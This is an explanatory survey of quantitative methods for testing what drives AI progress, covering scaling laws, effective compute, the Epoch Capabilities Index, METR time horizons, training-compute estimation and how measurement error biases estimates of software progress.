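# Quantitative methods for testing what drives AI progress

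## The rival explanations of AI progress

Quantitative methods for testing what drives AI progress use statistics and experiments to estimate how much each of several causes contributes. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, have increased their computing power, improved their training data and changed their methods at the same time, so very different explanations can fit the same rise in test scores. The techniques come from machine learning, statistics and the economics of innovation, and they use the same few quantities.

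### Compute, loss and the scaling law

A language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, its parameters. Training feeds the model text in short pieces called tokens, each a word or part of a word, and adjusts the parameters so that the model predicts the next token better. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that this takes. Researchers seldom count the operations one by one. They use an approximation:

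C ≈ 6ND

Here C is training compute, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The factor of six comes from *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020). Running a model on one token takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working backward through the model to find how each parameter should change takes about twice as many, so the total is about six. The approximation leaves out some smaller amounts of computation, such as work that grows with the length of the passage. DeepMind's 2022 model Chinchilla has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, which gives about 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP.

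Training has two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict a very large body of text. Post-training then trains the model further, for example through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behavior that scores well. The formula C ≈ 6ND approximates pretraining compute, and developers publish little about how much compute they use for post-training.

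Loss measures how badly a model predicts text that it has not seen, averaged per token. It is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A loss of 2 means that the model typically gave the right token a probability of about one in seven. A scaling law is a fitted formula that relates loss to model size, data or compute. The best-known one comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, who trained more than 400 models of different sizes and fitted their losses with this equation:

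L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because the next word of a text can't be fully predicted. A/N^α is the penalty for having a finite number of parameters, N, and B/D^β is the penalty for training on a finite amount of text, D. The constants A and B set the size of the penalties, and the exponents α and β set how fast they shrink as N and D grow.

In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) reconstructed much of the data from a chart and found that the published constants were flawed because the original fitting procedure had stopped too early. Their own fit gives E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, B = 2085.43, α = 0.3478 and β = 0.3658. For Chinchilla, the three terms are 1.817 + 0.082 + 0.075, a loss of about 1.974. With ten times the compute, divided evenly between more parameters and more tokens, the loss falls only to about 1.921,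 and each further improvement requires a multiple of the compute needed for the last.

Loss depends on how compute is divided between model size and training text, as well as on total compute. Under the corrected fit, a given amount of compute yields the lowest loss at around 20 tokens per parameter. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, notes that developers often depart from this ratio on purpose, training a small model on far more text because it is cheaper to run. The formula also only describes past training runs. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) tested it on models outside the range of the fit, and its errors grew as the models' compute got further from that range.

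### Software progress and effective compute

A scaling law holds for one training method and one kind of data. When either improves, the same compute produces a better model. Anson Ho's essay for the research group Epoch AI, *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), defines software progress as the fall over time in the training compute that a given capability requires, whether from better methods or better data. Many papers call this "algorithmic progress", which leaves out the role of data. Here, "algorithmic improvement" means only the part that comes from better methods.

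The efficiency gain of a change is the factor by which it cuts the compute needed for the same performance. DeepMind's Chinchilla used about the same compute as its earlier model Gopher, but it had a quarter as many parameters and learned from about four times as much text. In the corrected formula, a model with Gopher's proportions and compute has a loss of about 1.992. A model with Chinchilla's proportions reaches the same loss with a little over half the compute, an efficiency gain of about 1.9 without new hardware or a new architecture.

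Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the accumulated efficiency gain G. Because logarithms turn products into sums, the growth rates add:

growth in effective compute = growth in training compute + growth in efficiency

or, in symbols, d ln(GC)/dt = d ln C/dt + d ln G/dt. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, a report from Google DeepMind, put rough numbers into this sum. They take hardware per dollar to improve 1.5-fold a year, spending to grow 2.5-fold and efficiency to grow threefold, which multiplies to about 11-fold. On a logarithmic scale, compute then accounts for 55% of the growth and efficiency for 45%. With Anson Ho's personal best guess in the Epoch AI essay, software progress of about tenfold a year, the share of compute drops to 36%. The answer to "what drives progress?" thus depends heavily on a number that researchers know poorly.

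The identity is bookkeeping, and it holds whatever the causes are. Trouble starts when the efficiency gain itself depends on the amount of compute. Suppose that each 1% of extra compute raises the efficiency gain by s%. Then the sum becomes:

growth in effective compute = (1 + s) × growth in training compute + growth in efficiency at fixed compute

An analyst who assumes that s is zero will credit new inventions with progress that would have been impossible without bigger training runs.

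### Six explanations

The simplest explanation is more compute. Developers have increased the training compute of leading models four- to fivefold a year, and scaling laws imply that this alone lowers loss. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) examines language models from 2012 to 2023 and concludes that compute contributed more than better algorithms, although both mattered.

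A second explanation is that progress comes from a steady flow of new methods. Researchers find better optimizers (the procedures that adjust the parameters), network designs and training schedules. Each brings a small gain, and these gains multiply. Genewein and colleagues attribute efficiency gains largely to many incremental changes, with breakthroughs playing a smaller part.

Others credit better data. Developers once trained models on loosely filtered web pages, but now they filter heavily, choose the mixture carefully and add text written by other models. Beren Millidge argues for this explanation in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025). Anson Ho gives a reason to take it seriously in an essay for Epoch AI. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 appeared almost six years apart, so a tenfold efficiency gain each year would amount to a million-fold gain between them, yet their designs do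 not look different enough to explain a gain that large.

A few innovations may also have produced most of the progress because they help more at larger scale. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, distinguish these from ordinary innovations using a straight line, capability = k × log(compute) + b. An ordinary innovation raises b, which helps small and large training runs equally, while a scale-dependent one raises the slope k, so its benefit grows with compute. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, argue that two scale-dependent changes account for most of the historical gain: the move to the Transformer (the network design behind today's language models) and the rebalancing of model size and data that produced Chinchilla.

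A more recent explanation is that new post-training methods drive progress. Since 2024, developers have used reinforcement learning to produce reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) states that gains increasingly come from techniques applied after pretraining. This explanation overlaps with the others. Millidge observes that reinforcement learning began to work partly because pretrained models had become good enough to succeed at some tasks by themselves, and there is nothing for the training to strengthen if a model never succeeds.

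Finally, AI may be speeding up the research itself. Models write code, run experiments and propose ideas for their successors, so a better model leads to faster improvement. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff et al., 2026) models this as a feedback loop. A rough calculation in the paper suggests that the loop is getting stronger but is still too weak to keep progress accelerating without growth in compute or staff.

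These explanations predict different results for three tests, real or hypothetical. The first holds training compute at its present level. The second retrains an old method with today's compute and compares the result with a current model. The third compares developers within a single year, when all of them have access to the same published research.

| Explanation | Compute growth stops | Someone retrains an old method today | Developers compared in the same year |
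|---|---|---|---|
| More compute | Progress nearly stops. | The old method almost matches current models. | Scores follow compute; developers with equal compute score about the same. |
| Steady flow of new methods | Progress continues at the rate of efficiency growth. | The old method trails at every level of compute, and many small changes make up the gap. | At equal compute, scores match if developers share their methods and differ if they keep them secret. |
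| Better data | Progress continues until better data runs short. | The old method catches up once it trains on today's data. | At equal compute, developers with better data lead, above all in subjects that their data covers well. |
| A few innovations that pay off more at scale | Progress slows sharply, because existing innovations stop gaining in value. | The old method trails a little in small training runs and badly in large ones. | Large developers gain more than small ones from the same innovation. |
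| New post-training | Progress continues while developers can improve post-training or move compute into it. | An old pretraining method with today's post-training recovers most of the gain. | Models with similar pretraining differ widely, especially in mathematics and code, where checking answers is easy. |
| AI speeding up research | Progress continues and could accelerate, unless experiments need ever more compute. | The gain from each year's methods over the last grows in recent years. | Developers with the best internal AI tools improve fastest. |

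Some of these predictions are hard to tell apart. Retraining can show that a new method is better, but not whether a person or an AI system invented it. AI assistance would act through better methods, data or post-training, so listing it as a separate share alongside them counts the same gain twice. Halting compute growth would be the most informative test, but nobody has been able to run it on the whole industry.

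These explanations can all be partly true. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) compared 809 models from late 2022 to early 2025, allowing for release date and developer. Compute explained 80–90% of the performance differences at the frontier, as the compute explanation predicts. Among smaller models, however, some developers got up to 61 times as much out of their compute as others, which is consistent with better data or private methods. It is therefore useful to ask how much each factor contributes, though that question may not have a unique answer.

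When causes reinforce each other, the share of progress credited to each can depend on the order in which they are counted. In a hypothetical case, an innovation is worth a factor of 10 in small training runs and 100 in large ones, and compute grows a thousandfold from the small runs to the large. Effective compute then rises by a factor of 100,000, or five powers of ten. Counting the innovation first credits it with one power of ten and compute with four, so compute's share is 80%. Counting compute first credits it with three and the innovation with two, so compute's share is 60%. Both calculations are correct, so a percentage means little unless its author states the order or the rule for averaging over orders.

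### Why the shares matter

Forecasts diverge most when compute growth changes. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) forecast AI models' time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete at a given success rate. In their analysis, research progress depends on compute for experiments, so halving compute growth halves time horizon growth. Using OpenAI's projections of its own compute spending, they find that models able to complete month-long tasks with 80% reliability arrive seven years later than the simple trend implies. This result assumes that compute, not labor, limits research. If AI systems can replace researchers and need little extra compute for experiments, the delay could shrink or vanish.

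For governments, the shares determine what a limit on training compute would achieve. Suppose a rule forbids training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP. If software progress is threefold a year at every scale, a capability that needs 10²⁶ FLOP now will need only 10²⁵ in about two years, and the rule will no longer restrict it. At tenfold a year, this takes one year. How many developers then reach the capability depends on how much progress they share. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) points out that if leading companies keep their improvements secret, smaller developers' models could catch up much more slowly.

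Gundlach and colleagues conclude that if most efficiency gains depend on scale, a limit on compute would be more powerful, since it would also slow software progress. Cunningham and colleagues object that developers may have found methods that suit large training runs because they were planning large runs. Under a limit, developers would have reason to look for methods that work well at a fixed budget, and past data cannot show how many of those exist.

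## The data a test needs

To test any of these explanations, a researcher needs to know how capable each model is (the outcome), what went into it (the inputs) and when it came out. Anson Ho, writing for Epoch AI, attributes the wide spread of published estimates mostly to a shortage of good data on these points. Developers often keep their training compute secret, and few measures of capability stay useful for long.

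### Loss on unseen text

Loss is the most precise outcome measure available. It is averaged over millions of tokens of unseen text, so it can show even a small improvement, and it has no threshold past which all good models score the same.

It is much harder to compare the losses of two developers. Each uses its own tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, and a tokenizer that makes longer tokens gives the model fewer but harder predictions. Suppose that model A has a loss of 2.0 with tokens that average four bytes, while model B has a loss of 2.2 with tokens that average five. B looks worse. The usual correction is to divide by the length of the text instead of the number of tokens:

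bits per byte = loss per token / (bytes per token × ln 2)

This gives 0.72 for A and 0.63 for B, so B is in fact the better predictor.

No such conversion exists for differences in the test text. Computer code is more predictable than conversation, and a model trained on a lot of code will do well on it. If the test pages leaked into the training data, loss falls because the model has memorized them. Post-training a model to answer questions may make it more useful but worse at predicting ordinary web pages. Loss therefore works best for comparing models from one company, on the same text and with the same tokenizer. Readers can compare the loss curves that OpenAI and Anthropic have published with the same company's earlier results, but not directly with each other.

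### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks, allow comparisons between developers, but each one covers a narrow range of difficulty. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) joins many of them into one scale, 41 according to Epoch AI's *Overview* of the index. The method comes from educational testing, where examiners need to compare students who sat different exams. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives this equation:

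expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the capability of the model, D the difficulty of the benchmark and α the benchmark's slope. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. The slope sets how quickly scores rise around that point. In Epoch AI's example, WeirdML (unusual machine learning problems) and ARC-AGI (visual puzzles) both have a difficulty of 145.4, but WeirdML has a slope of 0.08 and ARC-AGI 0.21. A model with an ECI of 140 should score 39% on WeirdML and 25% on ARC-AGI. A model with an ECI of 150 should score 59% and 72%.

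Testing the same models on several benchmarks makes it possible to put those benchmarks on one scale. Suppose a model scores 72% on ARC-AGI, which implies a capability of about 150, and 30% on a new benchmark with a slope of 0.1. Solving the equation for D gives the new benchmark a difficulty of about 158.5, which is 8.5 points above the model's capability. Any other model that scores 50% on the new benchmark then has a capability of about 158.5, even if nobody tested it on ARC-AGI. In practice, Epoch AI estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes at once and reports a range of plausible values for each model.

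The zero and unit of the scale are arbitrary. Adding ten points to every capability and difficulty leaves the predicted scores unchanged, as does doubling them all and halving the slopes. Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Only differences between capability scores are meaningful, so these values don't imply that GPT-5 is 15% more capable.

Epoch AI fits the index to benchmark scores alone, without using compute or dates, which makes it useful for testing what drives progress. If compute had gone into the index, it would be circular to find that compute predicts it. However, the data are sparse. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the paper behind the index, used 1,324 scores for 179 models and 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible pairs. A single number also hides specialization. Several of Anthropic's Claude models did better than predicted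 on a coding benchmark and worse on one that uses images, so their position depends partly on how many benchmarks of each kind the index contains. Developers may also publish only their best results. Epoch AI limits this bias by running some benchmarks itself and using independent leaderboards, according to its *FAQ*.

### Time horizons

The time horizon has a more natural unit, hours of human work. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, developed it at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. They assembled 170 tasks, mainly in software engineering and machine learning, that take people anywhere from one second to 30 hours. They timed skilled professionals on most of the tasks and averaged the successful attempts, using the geometric mean. For 21 tasks they had no usable timings and estimated the length themselves. Each model then tried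 each task about eight times, and the researchers fitted a curve to its successes and failures:

probability of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(ln h − ln t)))

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the model's 50% time horizon and β sets how fast success falls as tasks get longer. The curve has the same S shape as in the ECI, but each task's difficulty is the measured time a person takes. A model with a time horizon of two hours and a β of 0.86 has about a 23% chance of succeeding on an eight-hour task. Its 80% time horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β), or about 24 minutes, which is a fifth of its 50% horizon. This ratio is typical, since Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons.

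They then fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the time horizon against release date. The slope gave a doubling time of about seven months for 2019 to 2025.

A two-hour time horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours. People often misread it as the time a model works alone, but models usually finish much faster than people do. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* likens the timed professionals to new hires or freelancers, who know little about the project. Someone who already knew the code would often need far less time.

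The estimates for individual models are rough. In a review of its own modeling choices, METR (2026) found that the selection of tasks alone often makes an estimate uncertain by a factor of two in either direction. The human timings are noisy as well, with about 80% of individual attempts falling within a factor of three of a task's true length. A model's estimated time horizon can even fall when its results improve. When METR changed every failure by Claude Opus 4.6 on tasks shorter than 15 minutes into a success, the model's time horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, because the curve that fitted the new results was steeper and crossed 50% at a shorter task length.

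The growth rate is more trustworthy, because many of these errors push all models in the same direction. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that a systematic error in the human times could shift time horizons by a factor of 2.3, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. It lacked the data to test whether stronger professionals worked on the harder tasks, which would make those tasks look too short and the doubling time wrong too. Changing the tasks can also change the measured growth rate. The revised task set in METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) lowered the time horizons of older models and raised those of newer ones, which cut the doubling time since 2024 from 109 to 89 days.

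### Saturation and the choice of scale

A benchmark saturates when the best models answer almost everything correctly, so that it no longer separates them. Under the ECI equation, one more ECI point adds about five percentage points to an ARC-AGI score near the middle of the range, but only 0.4 at 98%, where a few faulty questions can hide the gain completely. Benchmarks whose scores rise steeply with ECI saturate soonest. A model goes from 20% to 80% on ARC-AGI within about 13 ECI points, compared with 35 on WeirdML. Benchmark designers add to the problem by choosing questions that are only slightly too hard for current models. Epoch AI found that a shortage of benchmarks spanning a long series of models limited its study of trends.

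Time horizons have the same weakness, because long tasks are scarce. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, notes that the 95% confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. In May 2026 METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. That November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, which added much longer tasks and some that call for judgment, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one of these tasks, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the results useful.

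Most benchmarks consist of tasks that a computer can mark, and reinforcement learning works best on those same tasks. A study that relies on these benchmarks may therefore overstate how much post-training contributes to AI progress in general.

Even with perfect measurements, whether progress seems to speed up can depend on the scale. The table shows five hypothetical models released six months apart, on the assumption that five ECI points correspond to one doubling of the time horizon. Epoch AI found this to be roughly true when it launched the index.

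| Model | ECI | 50% time horizon | ARC-AGI score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 140 | 1 hour | 25% |
| 2 | 145 | 2 hours | 48% |
| 3 | 150 | 4 hours | 72% |
| 4 | 155 | 8 hours | 88% |
| 5 | 160 | 16 hours | 95% |

The three columns describe the same models, but the index rises steadily, the time horizon in hours accelerates, and the benchmark score rises more and more slowly. On a logarithmic axis, the time horizon also becomes a straight line.

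A logarithmic axis treats every tenfold increase in task length as the same amount of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used 228 tasks and 26 models to estimate how hard tasks of each length are for AI. Difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes of human time, but elsewhere it climbs steadily with the logarithm of the length. Going from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. A model series improving at a constant rate would pass through the 2-to-30-minute range quickly, and a chart of its time horizon would show a burst of progress. Epoch AI likewise intends ten ECI points to mean the same improvement anywhere on the scale, but this spacing follows from the S-shaped curve it chose, and other curves would space the models differently.

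Two equally capable models remain equal however the capability scale is stretched, so a researcher can compare them by the compute each needed, which has a natural unit. Claims about acceleration also require a scale with meaningful distances, because they depend on the size of the steps in capability as well as their order.

### Estimating training compute

Some developers publish their training compute. For those that don't, Epoch AI's *Estimation* guide describes two main methods. The preferred one counts operations with C ≈ 6ND. D must include every token each time the model processes it, so three passes through the same text triple the compute without adding new data. Many recent models are mixtures of experts, which use only part of their network for each token. For these, N is the number of active parameters. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion per token, so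 using the full number would overstate its compute 18-fold.

The second method works from the hardware:

C ≈ number of chips × training time × peak operations per second × utilization

Utilization is the fraction of peak speed that the chips reach in practice. In large training runs it is usually 30–50%, because chips spend time waiting for data from memory and from each other. Epoch AI's example is iGPT-L, a version of OpenAI's image model ImageGPT that took roughly 2,500 chip-days to train on Nvidia V100s, which can each perform 125 trillion operations per second. At 30% utilization, the estimate is 2,500 × 86,400 × 125 × 10¹² × 0.3, or 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP, and at 50% it is 1.35 × 10²² FLOP.

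Epoch AI labels its estimates of training compute "confident", "likely" or "speculative". It expects 90% of the estimates to be within a factor of 3 of the true value if confident, 10 if likely and about 31 if speculative. Its estimate for GPT-4 is speculative because it relies on secondhand reports about the hardware and the length of training. Compute is growing fourfold a year, so a 31-fold error equals about two and a half years of growth.

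When almost nothing about a model is public, analysts sometimes estimate its compute from its benchmark scores, based on how much a typical model would need to reach them. These estimates can't be used to test whether compute explains benchmark scores, so Epoch AI labels them to let researchers exclude them.

### Data quality, post-training and distillation

Dataset size can be measured in tokens, but there is no obvious unit for dataset quality. A database that records only size would show no difference between a trillion tokens of raw web text and a trillion tokens of carefully chosen text. Spending on data might serve as a rough substitute for a measure of quality. Anson Ho cites Surge AI, which supplies training data and had revenue of over $1 billion. But sales figures don't show which models benefited or by how much. In a study that records only compute and dates, gains from better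 data therefore look like gains from better methods.

Epoch AI records fine-tuning separately where it can, but Ho finds too little public information to estimate how fast post-training compute has grown. Leaving this compute out of the records biases results towards overstating software progress. Suppose two models have the same pretraining compute, but the developer of the newer one uses that amount again for reinforcement learning. The newer model has twice the training compute, but the records show no difference, so a researcher will credit the whole improvement to software progress. Compute used while answering causes a similar problem when measuring performance. A reasoning model scores higher when it is allowed to think for longer, so a score means little without the settings used to produce it.

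Distillation also hides compute. A developer trains a small "student" model to imitate a larger "teacher," which takes much less compute than learning the same skills from raw text. In an early example cited by Ho, the student DistilBERT kept 97% of the capabilities of its teacher, BERT, with 3% of the training compute. Counting only the student's compute, this is an efficiency gain of about 33 times, but DistilBERT needed a trained BERT to imitate, and training both models took 103% of BERT's compute.

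How much of the teacher's compute to count toward the student depends on the question. If ten students learn from one teacher, a fair share for each is 13% of the teacher's compute, which is the 3% the student uses itself plus a tenth of the teacher's total. A company that already owns the teacher needs only the extra 3%, while a newcomer without access to one needs the compute for both models. The Rosetta Stone paper avoids the issue by excluding distilled models from its estimate of software progress, but this works only for models whose developers disclose distillation.

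### What errors in compute do to a regression

The standard way to separate compute from other causes is a regression, which finds the weights that best fit a formula to data. A simple version is:

capability = a + b × log₁₀(compute) + g × date + noise

The coefficient b is the gain from ten times more compute, and g is the yearly gain at fixed compute. Random errors in the recorded compute make the regression less precise, and they also make the estimate of b too small and the estimate of g too large.

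The random part of the recorded figures has nothing to do with capability, so capability seems to respond only weakly to compute. Release dates, by contrast, are accurate, and compute has risen steadily over time. The date therefore stands in for the compute that the records get wrong. With a large number of models, the estimates approach these values:

estimated b = λb

estimated g = g + (1 − λ) × b × r

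Here r is the yearly growth in log₁₀(compute), and λ is the share of the variation in recorded compute that is real:

λ = (true variance) / (true variance + error variance)

Both variances are of log₁₀(compute) among models released at the same time, because the regression already uses the date to account for the common trend. Only the differences between these models remain for estimating b. The problem is severe because a threefold error in compute, though small compared with the variation over a decade, may be at least as large as those differences.

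In a hypothetical case, a tenfold increase in compute adds 10 index points, and each year adds 4 points at fixed compute. Compute grows fourfold a year, close to the 4.2-fold growth that Epoch AI measured for frontier models after 2018, so r is 0.6. About two thirds of the models released at any one time use compute within a factor of three of the average.

| 90% error range in recorded compute | λ | Estimated points per tenfold compute | Estimated points per year at fixed compute | Compute's share of progress | Implied software progress per year |
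|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No error | 1 | 10 | 4 | 60% | 2.5-fold |
| Factor of 3 | 0.75 | 7.5 | 5.5 | 45% | 5.4-fold |
| Factor of 10 | 0.40 | 4.0 | 7.6 | 24% | 79-fold |

The error distorts the estimate of software progress most, because that estimate depends on the ratio of the two coefficients, 10^(g/b), and the error inflates g while shrinking b. Adding more models to the dataset makes the estimates more precise but does not correct them.

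Random errors in the outcome do less harm, because noisy ECI scores make the estimates scatter more widely but don't shrink b toward zero. Some errors in compute don't bias b on average either, for instance when an analyst gives every poorly documented model the typical value for its group and the true values scatter evenly around it. Systematic errors can exaggerate the role of either compute or the date. Inferring compute from benchmark scores exaggerates the role of compute, because good methods then look like extra compute. Post-training compute that grows each year but is missing from the records exaggerates the role of the date.

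Researchers can sometimes correct for random error. If a model has two independent compute estimates, one from its parameters and one from its hardware, they can use only the variation the two estimates share. They can also deliberately add more random error, measure how the result changes and extrapolate back to zero error. METR tried this with the human completion times it uses to calculate time horizons. The correction lowered the 50% horizons of leading models by about 30%, but METR could not rule out a reduction as small as zero or as large as 60%. Both methods require researchers to have a good idea of how large the errors are, which they can only guess for secret training runs.

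### What is public and what only developers know

Epoch AI has the largest public database of its kind, and its *AI scaling* page listed more than 3,700 models in November 2026, going back to 1950, but few have a usable outcome, a compute estimate and a date. How many models a study can use depends on how strict its requirements are. Mertens and colleagues compared developers using 809 models, while the Rosetta Stone paper had capability scores for 179, not all with known compute. To measure how capability rises with compute when the training method is unchanged, the paper could use only three families of Meta's Llama models, with four models in each. Data on frontier models are even scarcer. Epoch AI's analysis of compute growth covered 63 models from 2018 onward, each among the ten largest training runs at its release, and utilization estimates existed for only 22 of them.

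Old models also become unavailable. Kwa and colleagues could no longer test the original GPT-3, so they tested a later model that OpenAI describes as equivalent and kept GPT-3's release date. Release dates are flawed too, because a company may finish a model months before announcing it, and the delay varies.

Developers hold most of the missing data. They know exactly how much compute they used, including for post-training and failed experiments, and what their data contained. They can measure the loss of every model on the same text, and they have unreleased models and internal comparisons between old and new methods. Outsiders seldom see any of this. Evaluators saw internal evidence for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of what they found most informative, describing the cuts as "aimed at removing confidential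 information that could accelerate other AI developers." Access did not resolve every question, since METR reports that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that Anthropic's own researchers were also unsure what to make of it.

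## Fitting a scaling law to historical models

A straight-line regression on compute and date treats every tenfold increase in compute as equally valuable. Scaling laws are more realistic because they predict that the benefit of size shrinks as models grow, and that a large model performs worse when it has too little data. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022) fitted a formula based on such a law, with an added term for the date, to historical image classifiers. Ho and colleagues did the same for language models in 2024, and much of the later debate about software progress concerns their result.

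### Adding the date to the formula

The constants in an ordinary scaling law describe a single training method. To cover a decade of changing methods, Ho and colleagues let each parameter and each token become more useful over time. In their formula, a model from year Y with N parameters performs like a model from a reference year Y₀ with N_eff parameters, and its D training tokens work like D_eff tokens:

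N_eff = N × e^(g_N × (Y − Y₀))

D_eff = D × e^(g_D × (Y − Y₀))

Here g_N and g_D are the yearly growth rates of parameter efficiency and data efficiency. Putting N_eff and D_eff into L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β gives the augmented scaling law:

L = E + (A/N^α) × e^(−α_year × (Y − Y₀)) + (B/D^β) × e^(−β_year × (Y − Y₀))

where α_year = α × g_N and β_year = β × g_D. Each penalty now shrinks when developers increase N or D, and also as the years pass. The fit gives values for α, α_year, β and β_year, and dividing them recovers the growth rates: g_N = α_year/α and g_D = β_year/β.

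Parameter efficiency doubles after a time T_N for which e^(g_N × T_N) = 2. Taking logarithms, and doing the same for data, gives:

T_N = ln 2 / g_N = (α/α_year) × ln 2

T_D = ln 2 / g_D = (β/β_year) × ln 2

Training compute is about 6ND, so effective compute is about 6 × N_eff × D_eff. With N and D fixed, it grows at the rate g_N + g_D, and its doubling time is:

T_C = ln 2 / (g_N + g_D) = 1 / (1/T_N + 1/T_D)

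If parameter efficiency doubles every 24 months and data efficiency every 12, effective compute doubles every 8 months. Equivalently, the training compute needed for a given loss halves every 8 months.

Each doubling time is the estimated benefit of scale divided by the estimated benefit of a later date. Random errors in the recorded sizes shrink the estimated benefit of scale, which shortens the doubling time and exaggerates software progress here too.

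The formula contains no information about the methods. It assumes that every developer in a given year has the same efficiency, which Anson Ho later called "clearly false" in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. Whitfill (2025) argues in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* that the estimates can be biased if developers choose their compute partly based on the quality of their methods.

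### Image classifiers

Erdil and Besiroglu used roughly a hundred classifiers that researchers had tested on ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs. Their outcome was accuracy, the share of test images that a classifier labels correctly with its first guess. Since accuracy can't exceed 100%, they modeled it as the product of two S-shaped curves:

accuracy = σ(C) × σ(D), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

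In this formula, C and D are effective compute and effective data on a logarithmic scale. C is a constant plus α_year × (year − 2012) plus α_compute × ln(compute), and D has the same form, with the number of training images in place of compute. A classifier needs high values of both C and D to score well, because a low value of either curve lowers the product. When both are high, the error rate is approximately A/compute^α + B/data^β, with A and B shrinking over time, so the formula is close to an augmented scaling law.

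The fit gave 0.159 for α_year and 0.154 for α_compute. One year therefore had the same effect as raising ln(compute) by 0.159/0.154 = 1.03, or using 2.8 times as much compute. Erdil and Besiroglu measured the uncertainty by bootstrapping, which means drawing many new datasets at random from the original one and refitting the formula to each. The mean doubling time was 8.95 months, equivalent to 2.5-fold growth a year. The 95% interval ran from 3.55 to 25.4 months, or from tenfold to 1.4-fold growth a year.

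The data alone were not enough to determine all the coefficients. In up to 5% of the resampled datasets, the fit produced very different values that explained the accuracies about equally well. Erdil and Besiroglu therefore added priors, which are assumptions made before seeing the data about the likely size of each coefficient. Their priors favored values near zero. This made the fit stable, but part of the answer now comes from the priors instead of the classifiers. Erdil and Besiroglu also assumed a constant rate of progress, because there were too few classifiers to estimate a separate rate for each year. They warn against concluding that the pace really was constant.

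### Language models from 2012 to 2023

Ho and colleagues collected more than 400 language models from about 200 papers and tested 25 models themselves. They measured performance by loss on one of three text benchmarks: WikiText-103 and WikiText-2, which consist of Wikipedia articles, and Penn Treebank, which is mostly newspaper text. About 231 models had a known loss, publication date, number of parameters and training set size, all of which the analysis required. The researchers left out distilled models and some other types that probably scale differently, and kept at most three models from each paper.

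In the first version of the study, from March 2024, the main estimates were α = 0.068, α_year = 0.004, β = 0.040 and β_year = 0.036. These give growth rates of about 0.06 for parameter efficiency and 0.90 for data efficiency, so T_N is almost 12 years, T_D about 9 months and T_C about 8.7 months. The published value of T_C is 8.4 months, the median over the resampled datasets. At that doubling time, the compute needed for a given loss fell by a factor of 2^(12/8.4) ≈ 2.7 a year.

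The final version appeared at the NeurIPS conference in December 2024 and has a much wider headline range. The table compares the two versions using 95% intervals throughout.

| Estimate | Doubling time in months | Efficiency gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| First version, preferred formula | 8.4 (4.5–14.3) | 2.7-fold (1.8–6.3) |
| First version, ten best fits combined | 7.8 (1.5–17.6) | 2.9-fold (1.6–256) |
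| Final version, preferred formula | 6.1 (2.4–14.8) | 3.9-fold (1.8–32) |
| Final version, different formulas combined | 7.5 (0.9–24.6) | 3.0-fold (1.4–10,000) |

Some of the change came from Ho and colleagues rechecking their data and correcting errors. They also changed how they combined formulas. The first version pooled the ten fits that predicted best, several of which could be the same formula with slightly different settings. The final version took one fit from each formula, so its interval better reflects how much the formulas' estimates differ. The first version's summary gave the interval for the preferred formula alone, 5 to 14 months, while the final version's summary gives the interval for the combined estimate, 2 to 22 months at the 90% level. The later intervals are wider mainly because they include uncertainty about which formula is right, which the first headline figure left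 out. Ho and colleagues are skeptical of the extremely fast rates at the short end.

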